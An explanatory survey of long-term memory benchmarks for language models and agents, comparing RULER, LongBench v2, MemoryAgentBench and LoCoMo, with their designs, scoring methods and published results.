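# How benchmarks for long-term memory in LLM agents differ from dialogue-memory and long-context benchmarks

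## What a memory benchmark tests, and five ways in which such benchmarks differ

A memory benchmark for language models is a standard test of how well a system uses what it received earlier. The test supplies a history, such as a long text, months of conversation or the record of a piece of work, and then sets questions or tasks that depend on it. These benchmarks often test very different abilities, from finding a single sentence to working out what state a computer was in at a given moment.

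A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. It handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and the number it can read at once is limited by its context window. Windows varied widely among models from 2025. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list 32,768 tokens for the open model Qwen3-32B and 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *AMA-Bench*, a benchmark of questions about agents' logs. A model cannot use text that falls outside its window, and a larger window only partly helps. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEM1* that computation increases with every token kept, and that irrelevant text weakens a model's reasoning even when the passage it needs is still in the prompt.

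An agent is a language model that works in steps. It takes an action, such as clicking a link or running a command, reads what comes back, and picks the next action. It acts on an environment, which returns an observation, such as a new web page, a table of results or an error message. The record of actions and observations is a trajectory. Zhao and colleagues write it as *h* = (*x*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *x* is the task, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that followed. The agent sees only these observations, never the full state of its environment. If it opened a file two hundred steps ago, it knows only what it kept of the record about that file.

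### What a memory system does

A memory system is software that stores a history and returns parts of it when a question or task arrives. Zhao and colleagues define it by two functions, Build and Retrieve. Build takes the history *h* and produces a stored state *m*. Retrieve takes that state and a query *q* and produces a context *c*, the text the model reads. The model then answers using only the query and the context.

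```
m = Build(h)
c = Retrieve(m, q)
answer = Model(q, c)
```

Build usually runs before anyone has asked a question, so its designer has to guess what will be useful, and Retrieve can't bring back what Build dropped. A wrong answer may occur because Build lost a detail, Retrieve failed to fetch it, or the model misread the right text, and it's impossible to determine which from the score alone.

None of this is specific to agents. *TrawMem* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces the trajectory with a dialogue. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) divides the process slightly more finely, into writing, management and reading.

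Papers differ on what counts as "memory". In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) define it as a compressed and distilled version of the past that a system builds up piece by piece, which a test that supplies the whole text at once can't directly evaluate. They still include models that hold everything in the context window as one kind of memory agent. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) instead keeps complete raw chat logs for a model to search. The definition by Build and Retrieve covers both approaches, because Build may only copy the history to disk. This breadth is useful because systems that compress nothing turn out to be serious competitors.

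### The designs that recur

Six families of design come up again and again, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask where the work happens.

The long-context baseline has no memory system. The model gets the raw history in its prompt. If the history is too long, Zhao and colleagues keep the beginning and the end and cut the middle.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, splits the history into chunks and gives the model the few that best match the question. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways of matching. Sparse retrieval counts shared words. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

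Systems that extract notes use a language model to rewrite the history as short facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for conversations that extracts candidate facts from each new pair of messages, compares them with the most similar stored notes, and then adds, updates or deletes notes or leaves the store unchanged. *SimpleMem* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites stretches of dialogue as self-contained statements, replacing pronouns with names and words like "yesterday" with calendar dates. It stores nothing for a stretch that is only small talk.

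A running summary can go further and leave Retrieve with nothing to choose between. The MEM1 agent of Zhou and colleagues, for example, rewrites one compact state at every turn and discards the earlier turns. MemoryBank (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) condenses each day's conversation into a summary and the daily summaries into a global one. It lets items fade by the formula *R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*), where *R* is retention, *t* is the time since the item last came up and *S* is a strength that grows by one with each recall. The original MemoryBank also stores and searches the raw conversation turns, whereas the version that Zhao and colleagues ran on agent logs stores summaries of 5,000-token segments, so their results apply to that version and not necessarily to the original.

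Graph systems record how things relate. In *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a language model extracts triples (one thing, a relation, another thing) from every passage and joins them into a graph. To answer a question, the system searches outward from the things the question names and ranks the original passages by how strongly the search reaches them. The paper's example is a question about a Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease. One passage gives the professor's university and another gives the research, but the search can combine them because Stanford and Alzheimer's both lead to the professor's node. Zhao and colleagues test HippoRAG 2, the version described in *From RAG to Memory* (2025).

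Agentic search keeps the history as raw text or files and does the work after a question is asked. Li and colleagues' agent uses no index or embeddings. It searches with ordinary terminal tools such as grep, which prints every line containing a given string. It then reads the text around the matches and uses what it learns to search again.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, make the main distinction in this collection, between index-based memory and agentic search. Index-based memory, which includes notes, summaries and graphs, fixes a structure before the question is known, so a question that the structure wasn't designed for may be unanswerable. Agentic search postpones the choice of structure but does more work on each question. Plain RAG falls between the two, since it prepares a search index in advance but leaves the text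 unchanged. *MGMem* (2026) also falls between them. It indexes conversations by recurring mentions of a friend or a project, makes no language-model calls to build the index, and returns the original dialogue.

### Marking the answers

Most of these benchmarks ask open questions, so a person or program has to decide whether "half past three" matches "03:30". The older method counts shared words. A common version, the F1 score, combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Chhikara and colleagues give an example of this method failing. The reference is "Alice was born in March", and the system answers "Alice is born in July". Three of five words match in each direction, so the false answer gets an F1 of 0.6. The correct one-word answer "March" would score 0.33.

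Some benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the system's answer and decides whether the two answers agree. The choice of scoring method can change which system ranks higher. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, a plain embedding retriever scores 42 per cent to Mem0's 21 under the judge, but 15 to Mem0's 23 on F1.

Zhao and colleagues checked their LLM judge, which may reply only yes or no, against human markers on 300 answers. The judge agreed with the humans on 278, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 15. Four other models given the same job agreed with the judge between 84.7 and 92.8 per cent of the time. This agreement is decent, but all 300 answers came from one strong model, GPT-5.2, and the vague or half-right answers of a weak memory system may be harder to mark. The judge's instructions also affect the results. Chen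 and colleagues warn that a lenient prompt can reverse the ranking of methods on questions about conversations, so they use a strict one. A lead of two or three points under an LLM judge is weak evidence that one method is better, particularly when the two scores come from different papers with different prompts.

### One fact in three forms

Take a single fact: a company's nightly backup starts at 03:30.

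In a document, the fact is one sentence on page 140 of an operations manual, and the question is when the backup starts. The system has to find the sentence and copy the time. Matching by similarity is well suited to this task because the question and the sentence share their main words, nothing else in the manual contradicts the sentence, and the order of the pages hardly matters.

Updates are harder to track in a chat. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that the backup starts at 02:00. Several sessions later, in the middle of a conversation about printers, the user adds that "we pushed it to half past three, by the way". A search for "backup" finds the March remark but can easily miss the correction, which never uses the word. The system has to work out what "it" refers to and treat the later remark as current. Rewriting pronouns and dates helps with this. But a system that deletes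 the outdated time can't answer a question about when the backup used to start, which is why the graph version of Mem0 marks old relations as invalid and keeps them.

In an agent's log, the fact is a value in a file called backup.conf, and nobody ever states it.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | print the file | start=02:00 |
| 30 | replace 02:00 with 03:30 | (no output) |
| 41 | replace 03:30 with 04:15 | error: file locked |
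| 56 | replace 03:30 with 05:00 | (no output) |

The value after step 41 is 03:30, and every shortcut gives a different answer. The newest value is 05:00. The value closest to the words "step 41" is 04:15, from an edit that failed. The only value that the environment ever printed is 02:00. To answer correctly, a system has to start from the last known state, apply each action that worked, skip the one that didn't, and stop at the right step. The evidence it needs includes a step number, an error message and the absence of output, which a memory system that favors personal facts would discard. Real questions also require reconstructing what happened. One in *AMA-Bench* asks which object is no longer visible after the agent moves at step 1. No line of the log records a disappearance, so the system has to compare two observations.

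A benchmark can also test memory without asking any questions, by making the system under test the agent itself. At step 57, the system has to schedule another job that mustn't overlap with the backup. If it misremembers, the result is a failed job rather than a wrong answer.

### The five axes

Zhao and colleagues compare nine benchmarks in a table whose columns make a reasonable set of axes. LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealTalk use conversations, and MemoryBench adds feedback from users. MemoryAgentBench, the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, delivers its material in pieces as if in a chat. QuALITY, RULER and LongBench v2 supply long texts. These are the entries, lightly reworded:

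| Benchmark | Interaction paradigm | Content source | Length in tokens | Representation | Memory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | dialogue | real and synthetic | 9K | language, images | episodic |
| LongMemEval | dialogue | synthetic | 115K | language | multi-session |
| MemoryAgentBench | dialogue | real and synthetic | 100K–500K | language | multi-domain |
| MemoryBench | dialogue | real and synthetic | 30K–380K | language | multi-session, feedback |
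| RealTalk | dialogue | real | 17K | language | multi-day |
| QuALITY | long context | real | 5K | language | multi-hop |
| RULER | long context | synthetic | 4K–128K | language | single-turn |
| LongBench v2 | long context | real | 8K–2M | language | document-level |
| AMA-Bench | agent and environment | real and synthetic | 57K | language, machine output | trajectory-based |

The paper doesn't define its columns, so the definitions have to come from the entries and from what the columns are evidently for.

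*Interaction paradigm* is whether the history is a document, a conversation or an agent's exchange with an environment, and whether the tested system only answers questions or also takes actions.

*Content source* is whether the history comes from real activity, a generator or both. A generator can produce a history of any length, and where it simulates a world, it can also compute the right answers. Recorded histories keep the clutter of actual use, but people have to write the questions. Real activity can include runs on other benchmarks, as in AMA-Bench, where many of the real logs record AI models working on those benchmarks' tasks.

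*Horizon length* is how much history the system must handle, in tokens, steps or sessions. These units have no fixed conversion rate. AMA-Bench's software-engineering logs average 103 steps and 19,000 tokens, while its open-ended tool-use logs average 41 steps and 289,000 tokens. Published lengths for the same benchmark also differ. This table lists LoCoMo at 9,000 tokens and RealTalk at 17,000. Chhikara and colleagues report 26,000 per conversation for LoCoMo, and Hu and colleagues estimate roughly 375,000 for RealTalk.

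*Representation type* is the form of the content, which may be natural language, images, code, tables, JSON (a text format for structured data) or the text of web pages. It matters because most extraction prompts are written for prose, where a summary can drop much of the wording without losing information. But dropping even one character from a file path or a database query may lose the answer.

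*Memory organisation* is whether the test's history is one text, several sessions, one trajectory or many trajectories, and how its parts depend on one another.

### Where the table misleads

"Interaction paradigm" covers two separate questions: who or what produced the history, and whether the tested system does anything except answer. AMA-Bench's own entry, "agent and environment", is true of the logs, but the tested system never interacts with an environment. It reads a finished trajectory once, its store then stays fixed, and it answers each question separately. This is post-hoc question answering, as in LoCoMo. Zhao and colleagues are open about this and have a decent reason for it, since a failed task mixes memory errors with bad planning and clumsy tool use. Even so, the label can mislead readers into thinking that the tested system is acting.

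Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, avoid this by giving interactivity its own column. They mark AMA-Bench, which uses agent logs, as non-interactive, and they also list AMemGym, an interactive benchmark of personalised conversation. Whether a benchmark is interactive is therefore a separate question from whether it uses conversations or agent logs. Chen and colleagues partly make the same separation by sorting benchmarks into question answering, question answering about trajectories, and real agentic tasks.

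In the case of MemoryAgentBench, "dialogue" describes only how the system receives the material. Most of the material began as something else, including novels, document collections and sets of banking queries with category labels. Hu and colleagues cut these into pieces and feed them to the system in order, as chat messages. A high score is therefore not evidence that a system can follow two people talking.

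The memory organisation column has a bigger problem, because its entries describe different properties. "Multi-hop" means that questions need several pieces of evidence. "Multi-day" refers to the time span, "multi-domain" to subject matter, and "single-turn" to how many messages the model gets. One benchmark can fit several of these labels, so two benchmarks with different entries may not differ in organisation at all. For example, 72 per cent of a sample of AMA-Bench's real-world questions are multi-hop by the paper's count, yet the column lists QuALITY as "multi-hop" and AMA-Bench as "trajectory-based".

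The column also describes the tests, but it is easy to misread as a description of memory systems because the same terms are used for both. For LoCoMo, "episodic" describes the conversations in the test. In PlugMem, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues run, the episodic store holds the raw record. A graph system can be tested on separate chat sessions, and a note-taking system can be tested on one long trajectory. Separate entries for how the history is divided and how its parts depend on each other would remove most of the confusion. For example, the backup manual is one text whose sentences hardly depend on each other. The chat is a series of sessions in which a later remark can cancel an earlier one. The log is a single trajectory in which the value at step 41 depends on every successful edit before it.

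## Long texts read at once or in pieces: RULER, LongBench v2 and MemoryAgentBench

The best-known test of long-context models, the needle in a haystack, resembles finding the backup time on page 140 of a manual. A tester hides one short fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model for it at the end. Greg Kamradt's 2023 version hid a sentence about San Francisco among Paul Graham's essays. The test is easy to run at any length, but a model can pass by matching words, as it can with the manual. By 2024 most long-context models scored almost perfectly.

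### RULER: a harder haystack

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) expands this one test into thirteen tasks of four kinds. A program generates all the inputs, so testers can set length and difficulty separately.

The retrieval tasks keep the needle but make it harder to find. Each needle pairs a key with a value, such as the word "long-context" with the number 12345. One version adds decoy needles with other keys, and in the extreme case the whole haystack is decoys. In other versions, the model must return every value for a key that has several, or the values for several keys at once.

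Variable tracking scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345. The task somewhat resembles following a setting through an agent's log, except that each variable gets its value only once, so the model never has to work out which of two values is current.

In aggregation tasks, a model must find the most common words in a long list. In one of them, the word of rank *k* makes up a share *k*^(−α)/ζ(α) of the list, where the zeta function ζ(α) makes the shares add up to one. Hsieh and colleagues treat the top word as noise and ask for the next three. With α = 2, the least common correct word makes up about 3.8 per cent of the list and the next word in rank about 2.4 per cent, so a model has to keep a rough count over the whole input. A smaller α narrows the gap.

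The question-answering tasks take questions from existing datasets of short passages and bury the right passage among others from the same dataset.

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models at 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. They scored each model by the share of expected strings that appeared in its output, averaged over the thirteen tasks. They defined a model's "effective" context length as the longest tested length at which it scored above 85.6 per cent, which is what an older model, Llama2-7B, scored at 4K tokens.

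| Model (2024) | Claimed window | Score at 4K | At 64K | At 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 96.5 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 94.7 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 95.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |

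The effective length was a useful check on advertised context windows, but it is a crude measure. At 64K, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.9 points below the threshold and GLM4 scores 1.1 points above it, so Llama 3.1 8B gets half the effective length of GLM4. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM4 get the same effective length, although their scores differ by 16.5 points at 128K. LWM loses far fewer points than Llama 3.1 70B as the text grows, but it never reaches the threshold because it scores poorly even on short inputs.

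Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of Yi-34B, which has a claimed window of 200K tokens. At 128K, over 80 per cent of its answers to one word-counting task copied the worked example at the top of the prompt. Filling the haystack with decoys lowered its score by about 40 points at 256K. A Mistral model sometimes answered the same counting task with "the", "an" and "a", which are common words in English but not in the list. These failures don't show up when a model only has to find one odd sentence.

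Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether variable tracking or word counting predicts performance on real long documents, and they recommend more realistic tests where those exist. Prompt format can also affect scores. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which used RULER at 128K as its main long-context test, describes scores of about zero on the question-answering tasks because the model wrote further questions in the same style instead of answering.

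### RULER scores in 2026

At its original lengths, RULER no longer separates strong models very well. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster attention, reports scores at 128K of 95.0 per cent for the open model GLM-5.1 and 93.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models would have an effective length beyond 128K, the longest of RULER's original lengths.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with length. *Merlin* (2026) gives results for commercial models on 50 examples per task. Gemini got every example right on one of the decoy tasks at both 8K and 16K tokens. On a question-answering task, Claude scored 76 per cent at 8K and 74 per cent at 16K, and GPT-5.1 also scored 76 per cent at 8K. These inputs are far shorter than current context windows, so the errors probably come from the questions themselves or from strict string matching.

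RULER becomes difficult again with longer inputs. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) extended it to 10 million tokens, well past the context windows that the models' makers advertise. At that length, Qwen-3.8-27B scored 59.9 when it read the whole input with ordinary attention. For every method they tried, scores fell most on two of the decoy tasks and the common-words task. The sample is small (20 prompts per task above 1 million tokens), but the results match the 2024 pattern, in which models lose accuracy first on tasks where the whole text looks relevant.

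### LongBench v2: documents that people had read

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses real material instead, and so gives up control over length. Its 97 annotators, who all had or were studying for a degree, uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote a four-option multiple-choice question about each upload. The 503 questions cover single documents, groups of documents, code repositories, tables and knowledge graphs, long dialogues, and material from which the model has to learn something new. In one task, the model has to identify the killer in a detective novel, and in another it has to translate from Kalamang, a language it must learn from a vocabulary book in the prompt.

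The texts run from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000 and a mean of 104,000. Zhao and colleagues list the range under tokens in the table above, but Bai and colleagues counted words, and the same text has more tokens than words. For 108 of the questions, the text is longer than 128,000 words and so can't fit in a window of 128,000 tokens. Most of the models in the original study had windows of that size, so they read only the beginning and the end of these texts.

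Bai and colleagues filtered LongBench v2 for difficulty by sending a question back to its author if three language models all answered it correctly, or if a human reviewer with a search function solved it within three minutes. The reviewers scored 53.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 50.1 per cent when it answered directly, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 57.7 per cent. This doesn't show that o1-preview understands long documents better than people do, because the reviewers were allowed to give up after 15 minutes, which is too little time to read a novel.

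Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could answer without reading the full text. With no documents, GPT-4o scored 33.1 overall and 40 on the single-document questions, perhaps because some of the books were in its training data. In a second test, using RAG, each model received only the 512-token chunks most similar to the question and its options. GPT-4o came within 0.6 points of its full-text score, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32K tokens of retrieved chunks than with the full 128K window. Retrieval can therefore beat the long-context baseline, even on questions whose writers were told to avoid simple look-ups.

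Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard with 63.3 per cent, but the newest entries date from July 2025. Qi and colleagues give figures from late 2026 of 53.9 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 51.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Those runs had extended reasoning switched off and input capped at 128K tokens, so they surely understate what the best 2026 systems can do. On the leaderboard, one Qwen3 model scores 11.6 points higher when it writes out its reasoning first.

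In the paper by Qi and colleagues, the same two models score about 94 or 95 on RULER at 128K but little more than 50 on LongBench v2. Part of that gap arises because Bai and colleagues removed questions that models found easy, but part must arise because working something out from a book is harder than finding a string. An advantage of RULER is that testers can hold the task fixed and vary only the length. In LongBench v2, the short and long texts come with different tasks, and models often score no worse on the longest texts. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tries to combine realism with scale by having language models work with human annotators to draft questions on 1,500 natural texts in English and Chinese, each 8K to 256K tokens long.

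LongBench v2 includes 20 questions, 4 per cent of the benchmark, about the histories of language-model agents playing games with each other. These histories have a median length of 13,000 words, and the tested model reads each one as it reads a novel, all at once and with the question attached.

### MemoryAgentBench: the same texts in pieces

Hu and colleagues changed that last condition in MemoryAgentBench. They took long-context datasets, added two of their own, and cut each text into chunks *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ of 512 or 4,096 tokens. The system receives the chunks in order and updates its store after each one. The questions *q*₁, …, *q*ₘ come after the last chunk. Each text usually has many questions, up to 200 for film recommendations, because building a store from a million tokens to answer one question would be wasteful. The benchmark has 2,071 questions on texts of 103K to 1.44M tokens.

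Each chunk comes in a message in which the user asks the system to memorise it for later. The system therefore has to decide what to keep before it sees the question, though the message includes a hint about the kind of question. For novels that the system will have to summarise, the user says that a summary will be requested, and for lists of changing facts, the user mentions that the order will matter.

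A model that keeps the chunks in its context window does not have to make this decision. It rejoins the chunks and reads them with the question, dropping the oldest when the window is full. If everything fits, MemoryAgentBench is essentially a long-context benchmark for such a model.

Hu and colleagues sort the tasks into four competencies. The table shows the average scores of five systems. GPT-4o-mini answers the questions in every row except the second. BM25 is a standard method of ranking chunks by the words they share with the query.

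| System | Accurate retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 128K window | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, 400K window | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| BM25 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

**Accurate retrieval** means finding the right passage. Two of its tasks reuse RULER's question-answering data, extended to 197K and 421K tokens. In another, EventQA, the model is given up to five events from a novel and picks which of six candidates came next. Most of the RAG systems beat GPT-4o-mini on its own, and Hu and colleagues conclude that RAG is superior here. Their results at shorter lengths suggest that GPT-4o-mini falls behind because of its small window. On the single-passage questions it scores 84 at 51K tokens and 83 at 104K,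 then drops to 64 at 197K, when the text no longer fits. At that length, BM25 scores 66 and GPT-4.1-mini, with a window of 1 million tokens, scores 83. Retrieval helps when the text is too long for the model's window, but these scores don't show that it works better than reading the whole text.

**Test-time learning** means learning a task from examples in the history. In one task, the system receives thousands of bank customers' queries, each labelled with a number for one of 77 categories, and then has to label new queries. The numbers are arbitrary, and without the examples GPT-4o-mini gets 0.6 per cent on classification. With them, it averages 82 per cent over five such datasets. In another task, the system reads over a thousand conversations about films and recommends titles for a new one. This is much harder, and no system scores above 18.3.

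Hu and colleagues present this competency as learning a skill rather than looking up facts. That description seems too generous for the banking queries. In a separate run with GPT-4.1-mini, BM25 fetched a single chunk of 4,096 tokens and the model got 83 per cent right, so looking up a few similar queries and copying their number is enough to answer most of them. Reading all 104K tokens of examples raised the score to 93, so the long-context model does learn something more, but this adds only ten points.

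**Long-range understanding** covers questions about a whole text, such as summarising a novel or solving a detective story. Long-context models lead clearly in the main results. On the summaries, GPT-4o-mini alone scores 28.9, BM25 19.0 and Mem0 4.8. A further experiment on 30 books shows that most of the gap comes from how much text reaches the model. A summary needs most of the book, and the usual ten chunks contain too little of it. With about 40K tokens of text, GPT-4.1-mini scored 16.4 when reading the truncated book, 15.8 with BM25 and 18.7 with the multi-part memory system MIRIX. With about 113K tokens, the scores were 39.7, 38.0 and 38.8. The choice of memory system hardly matters for this task once equal amounts of text reach the model.

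**Selective forgetting** tests how systems handle facts that change. Hu and colleagues built the FactConsolidation dataset from pairs of statements, one true and one altered to contradict it. They number all the statements, put the altered one later, and tell the system to use the higher-numbered statement when two conflict. A single-hop question needs one fact, such as the country where a tool was created. A multi-hop question chains several, such as where somebody's spouse died. At 262K tokens, GPT-5-mini answers 78 per cent of the single-hop questions correctly, GPT-4o 60, BM25 48 and Mem0 18. On the multi-hop questions, GPT-5-mini gets 28 per cent and no other system gets more than 7.

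The task is solvable. On a 6K-token version, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 100 on single-hop questions and 80 on multi-hop questions. At 32K tokens, which fits easily in any current model's context window, its scores fell to 61 and 14.

"Forgetting" is a misleading name for what this measures, and "conflict resolution" would be more accurate. Hu and colleagues argue that the task calls for actively removing outdated information, but the score depends only on the final answer. BM25 deletes nothing and still beats every system in the main comparison that rewrites its memory, except HippoRAG 2, which also keeps the original passages. The numbering makes the conflict much easier to settle than in ordinary conversation, where statements aren't numbered.

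### What feeding in pieces adds

The most obvious addition is a write step, which can be slow. Building Mem0's store from the 421K-token text in 512-token chunks took 10,804 seconds, or three hours, while BM25 took about a tenth of a second. Hu and colleagues therefore used 4,096-token chunks for Mem0 and some other slow systems throughout the main comparison. This cut Mem0's build time to 22 minutes but may have lost some detail.

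Writing notes can also lose information, and the 51K-token version of the single-passage questions gives a fairly clean measure of how much. GPT-4o-mini scores 84 when it reads the full text, which fits in its window, and 31 when it answers from Mem0's notes. Most of the 53-point difference must come from how Mem0 stored and retrieved the text. Some of it may arise because Mem0 is designed for conversations and here received encyclopedia-style passages. The banking queries show a similar gap, with BM25 scoring 89 per cent and Mem0 35. A note about what a customer wanted doesn't help with this task if it leaves out the number at the end.

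The loss comes from compressing the text, not from receiving it in pieces. BM25 also receives the text in pieces, but it stores each one unchanged. An elaborate store can also do better than reading the full text. On questions that need several documents, MIRIX with GPT-4.1-mini scored 75, while GPT-4.1-mini with all 421K tokens in its window scored 66. Hu and colleagues put the running cost per question at 1.6 cents for MIRIX and 4.3 cents for the full text.

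The third addition is that a later chunk can make an earlier one wrong. In a RULER task with almost the same structure as FactConsolidation, one key has two values at different places in the text. The correct answer there is both values, whereas in FactConsolidation it is the later one. Overwriting old values would therefore help a memory system on FactConsolidation but make it fail the RULER task. Single-pass benchmarks can also include contradictions, but only a system that writes to memory as it reads has to choose between overwriting the old value and keeping both.

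### What stays the same

The history is still a text finished before the test began. Most of it is ordinary prose, with some labelled sentences and numbered facts, and it contains no error messages or web pages returned by an action. The system can't influence what comes next. Each chunk even comes with a ready-made reply in which the assistant confirms that it has memorised the content.

Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately to keep planning errors out of the score, as Zhao and colleagues did with their finished agent logs. This is sensible for comparing memory stores, but it means a system's mistakes never affect the input it receives later. If the system misfiles a fact from chunk 12, chunk 13 stays the same.

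This mixture explains why other researchers disagree about where MemoryAgentBench belongs. Zhao and colleagues class it with the dialogue benchmarks, which fits the way the material arrives. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about the past work of web agents, classes it as general long context. That fits the content, apart from the reused chat histories and the film conversations, and a model with a large enough context window can treat all the material as one long prompt. For someone choosing a memory system for a chat assistant, the long-context label is the safer guide.

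## LoCoMo: questions about a long conversation between two people

LoCoMo's history is a conversation from the start, unlike most of MemoryAgentBench's material. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) simulated pairs of people chatting online for months and asked questions about what they had told each other. Companies that sell memory systems later adopted LoCoMo as their main benchmark for comparing those systems, although it was not built for that purpose.

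### Making the conversations

Each speaker is a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a persona and a timeline. The persona starts as four or five sentences from an older chat dataset, which the model expands with details such as a name, a job, habits and relationships. Another model then writes up to 25 dated events from six to twelve months of that person's life and links causes to effects. In one timeline, a man who wants to manage a hotel enrolls in a hotel management course in July and posts about it three months later.

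The two models then talk, one session at a time. Before replying, each gets a summary of earlier sessions, some stored notes about the speakers, the current session so far and any events in its persona's life since the last session. To send an image, a model writes a caption, turns it into search terms and takes an image from the web. The other model reads a machine-written caption of that image and reacts. Human annotators then edited nearly 15 per cent of the turns and removed or replaced about 19 per cent of the images to fix contradictions and mismatched images.

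The resulting dataset has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions, 588 turns and 91 images each, and 1,986 questions in total. Its content is better described as synthetic with human corrections, though Zhao and colleagues list it as "real and synthetic". Oddly, the speakers themselves relied on summaries and notes, so a conversation can refer back only to what a simple memory system had kept.

Maharana and colleagues replaced every image with its caption for the questions, so the tested system reads only text. They set two other tasks: summarising the events in each speaker's life and continuing the conversation with images. Most memory papers report results only for the questions.

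### Five types of question

The illustrative examples below are based on a conversation from Maharana and colleagues' paper. On 25 May 2023, Melanie tells Caroline that she ran a charity race for mental health "last Saturday". The scores are F1, which measures word overlap.

| Type | Questions | Example | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop (one session) | 841 | What cause did Melanie's race support? | 95.1 | 72.3 |
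| Multi-hop (several sessions) | 282 | What are Caroline's plans for work and family? | 85.8 | 51.5 |
| Temporal | 321 | On what date did Melanie run the race? | 92.6 | 51.4 |
| Open-domain (needs outside knowledge) | 96 | Which degree would suit the career Caroline is considering? | 75.4 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial (no answer exists) | 446 | When did Caroline run the charity race? | 89.4 | 15.7 |
| All | 1,986 | | 87.9 | 51.6 |

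GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score of the models in the 2024 study, so these numbers are out of date, but the adversarial scores are still interesting. Llama 3 70B, reading only the last 4K tokens, scored 80.0 on those questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 34.8 to 14.8 as its window grew from 4K to 16K. A model given little of the conversation tends to find nothing relevant, which is the right response to these questions, while a model given all of it may find the race Melanie ran and attribute it to Caroline.

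The study also gave early evidence that note-taking helps. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.9 with a 16K context window and 43.3 when it received the five most relevant notes about the speakers. It scored only 32.0 when it received ten session summaries, even though retrieval found the right session 84.7 per cent of the time. The summaries had probably dropped details needed to answer the questions.

### 9K, 16K or 26K tokens

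Papers give three lengths for what looks like one dataset. Maharana and colleagues report an average of 16,618 tokens per conversation.

The 9K figure seems to describe an earlier, larger version with shorter conversations. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that links notes together, gives this figure alongside 7,512 questions, almost four times the current number. Yet when Xu, Mei and colleagues put a whole conversation in the prompt, it took 16,910 tokens. The old figure still appears in 2026, including in the table in *MemGym* by Xu and colleagues, a different group.

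Chhikara and colleagues, who built Mem0, count 26,031 tokens. The extra 9,400 may come from dates, speaker names and captions added to the text, or from a different way of counting.

By any of these counts, a whole conversation fits in even a fairly small current context window, so LoCoMo can't show that a memory system is necessary. It can show that using one takes less compute than reading the whole conversation.

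### The Mem0 paper and its rivals

Chhikara and colleagues published the first big comparison of memory products on LoCoMo in April 2025. They left out the adversarial questions, saying that reference answers were unavailable, and used the other 1,540. Most later work does the same, including *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). All systems in this table used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions, and an LLM judge marked the answers.

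| Method | Tokens given to the model | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9 |
| Mem0 with graph | 3,616 | 68.4 |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9 |
| Zep | 3,911 | 66.0 |
| Best RAG setting | about 512 | 61.0 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT memory | 4,437 | 52.9 |

So the best score came from using no memory system. Mem0's advantage is speed, which is a fair argument for using it in a product. It returned 95 per cent of its answers within 1.44 seconds, compared with 17.1 seconds when the model was given the whole conversation.

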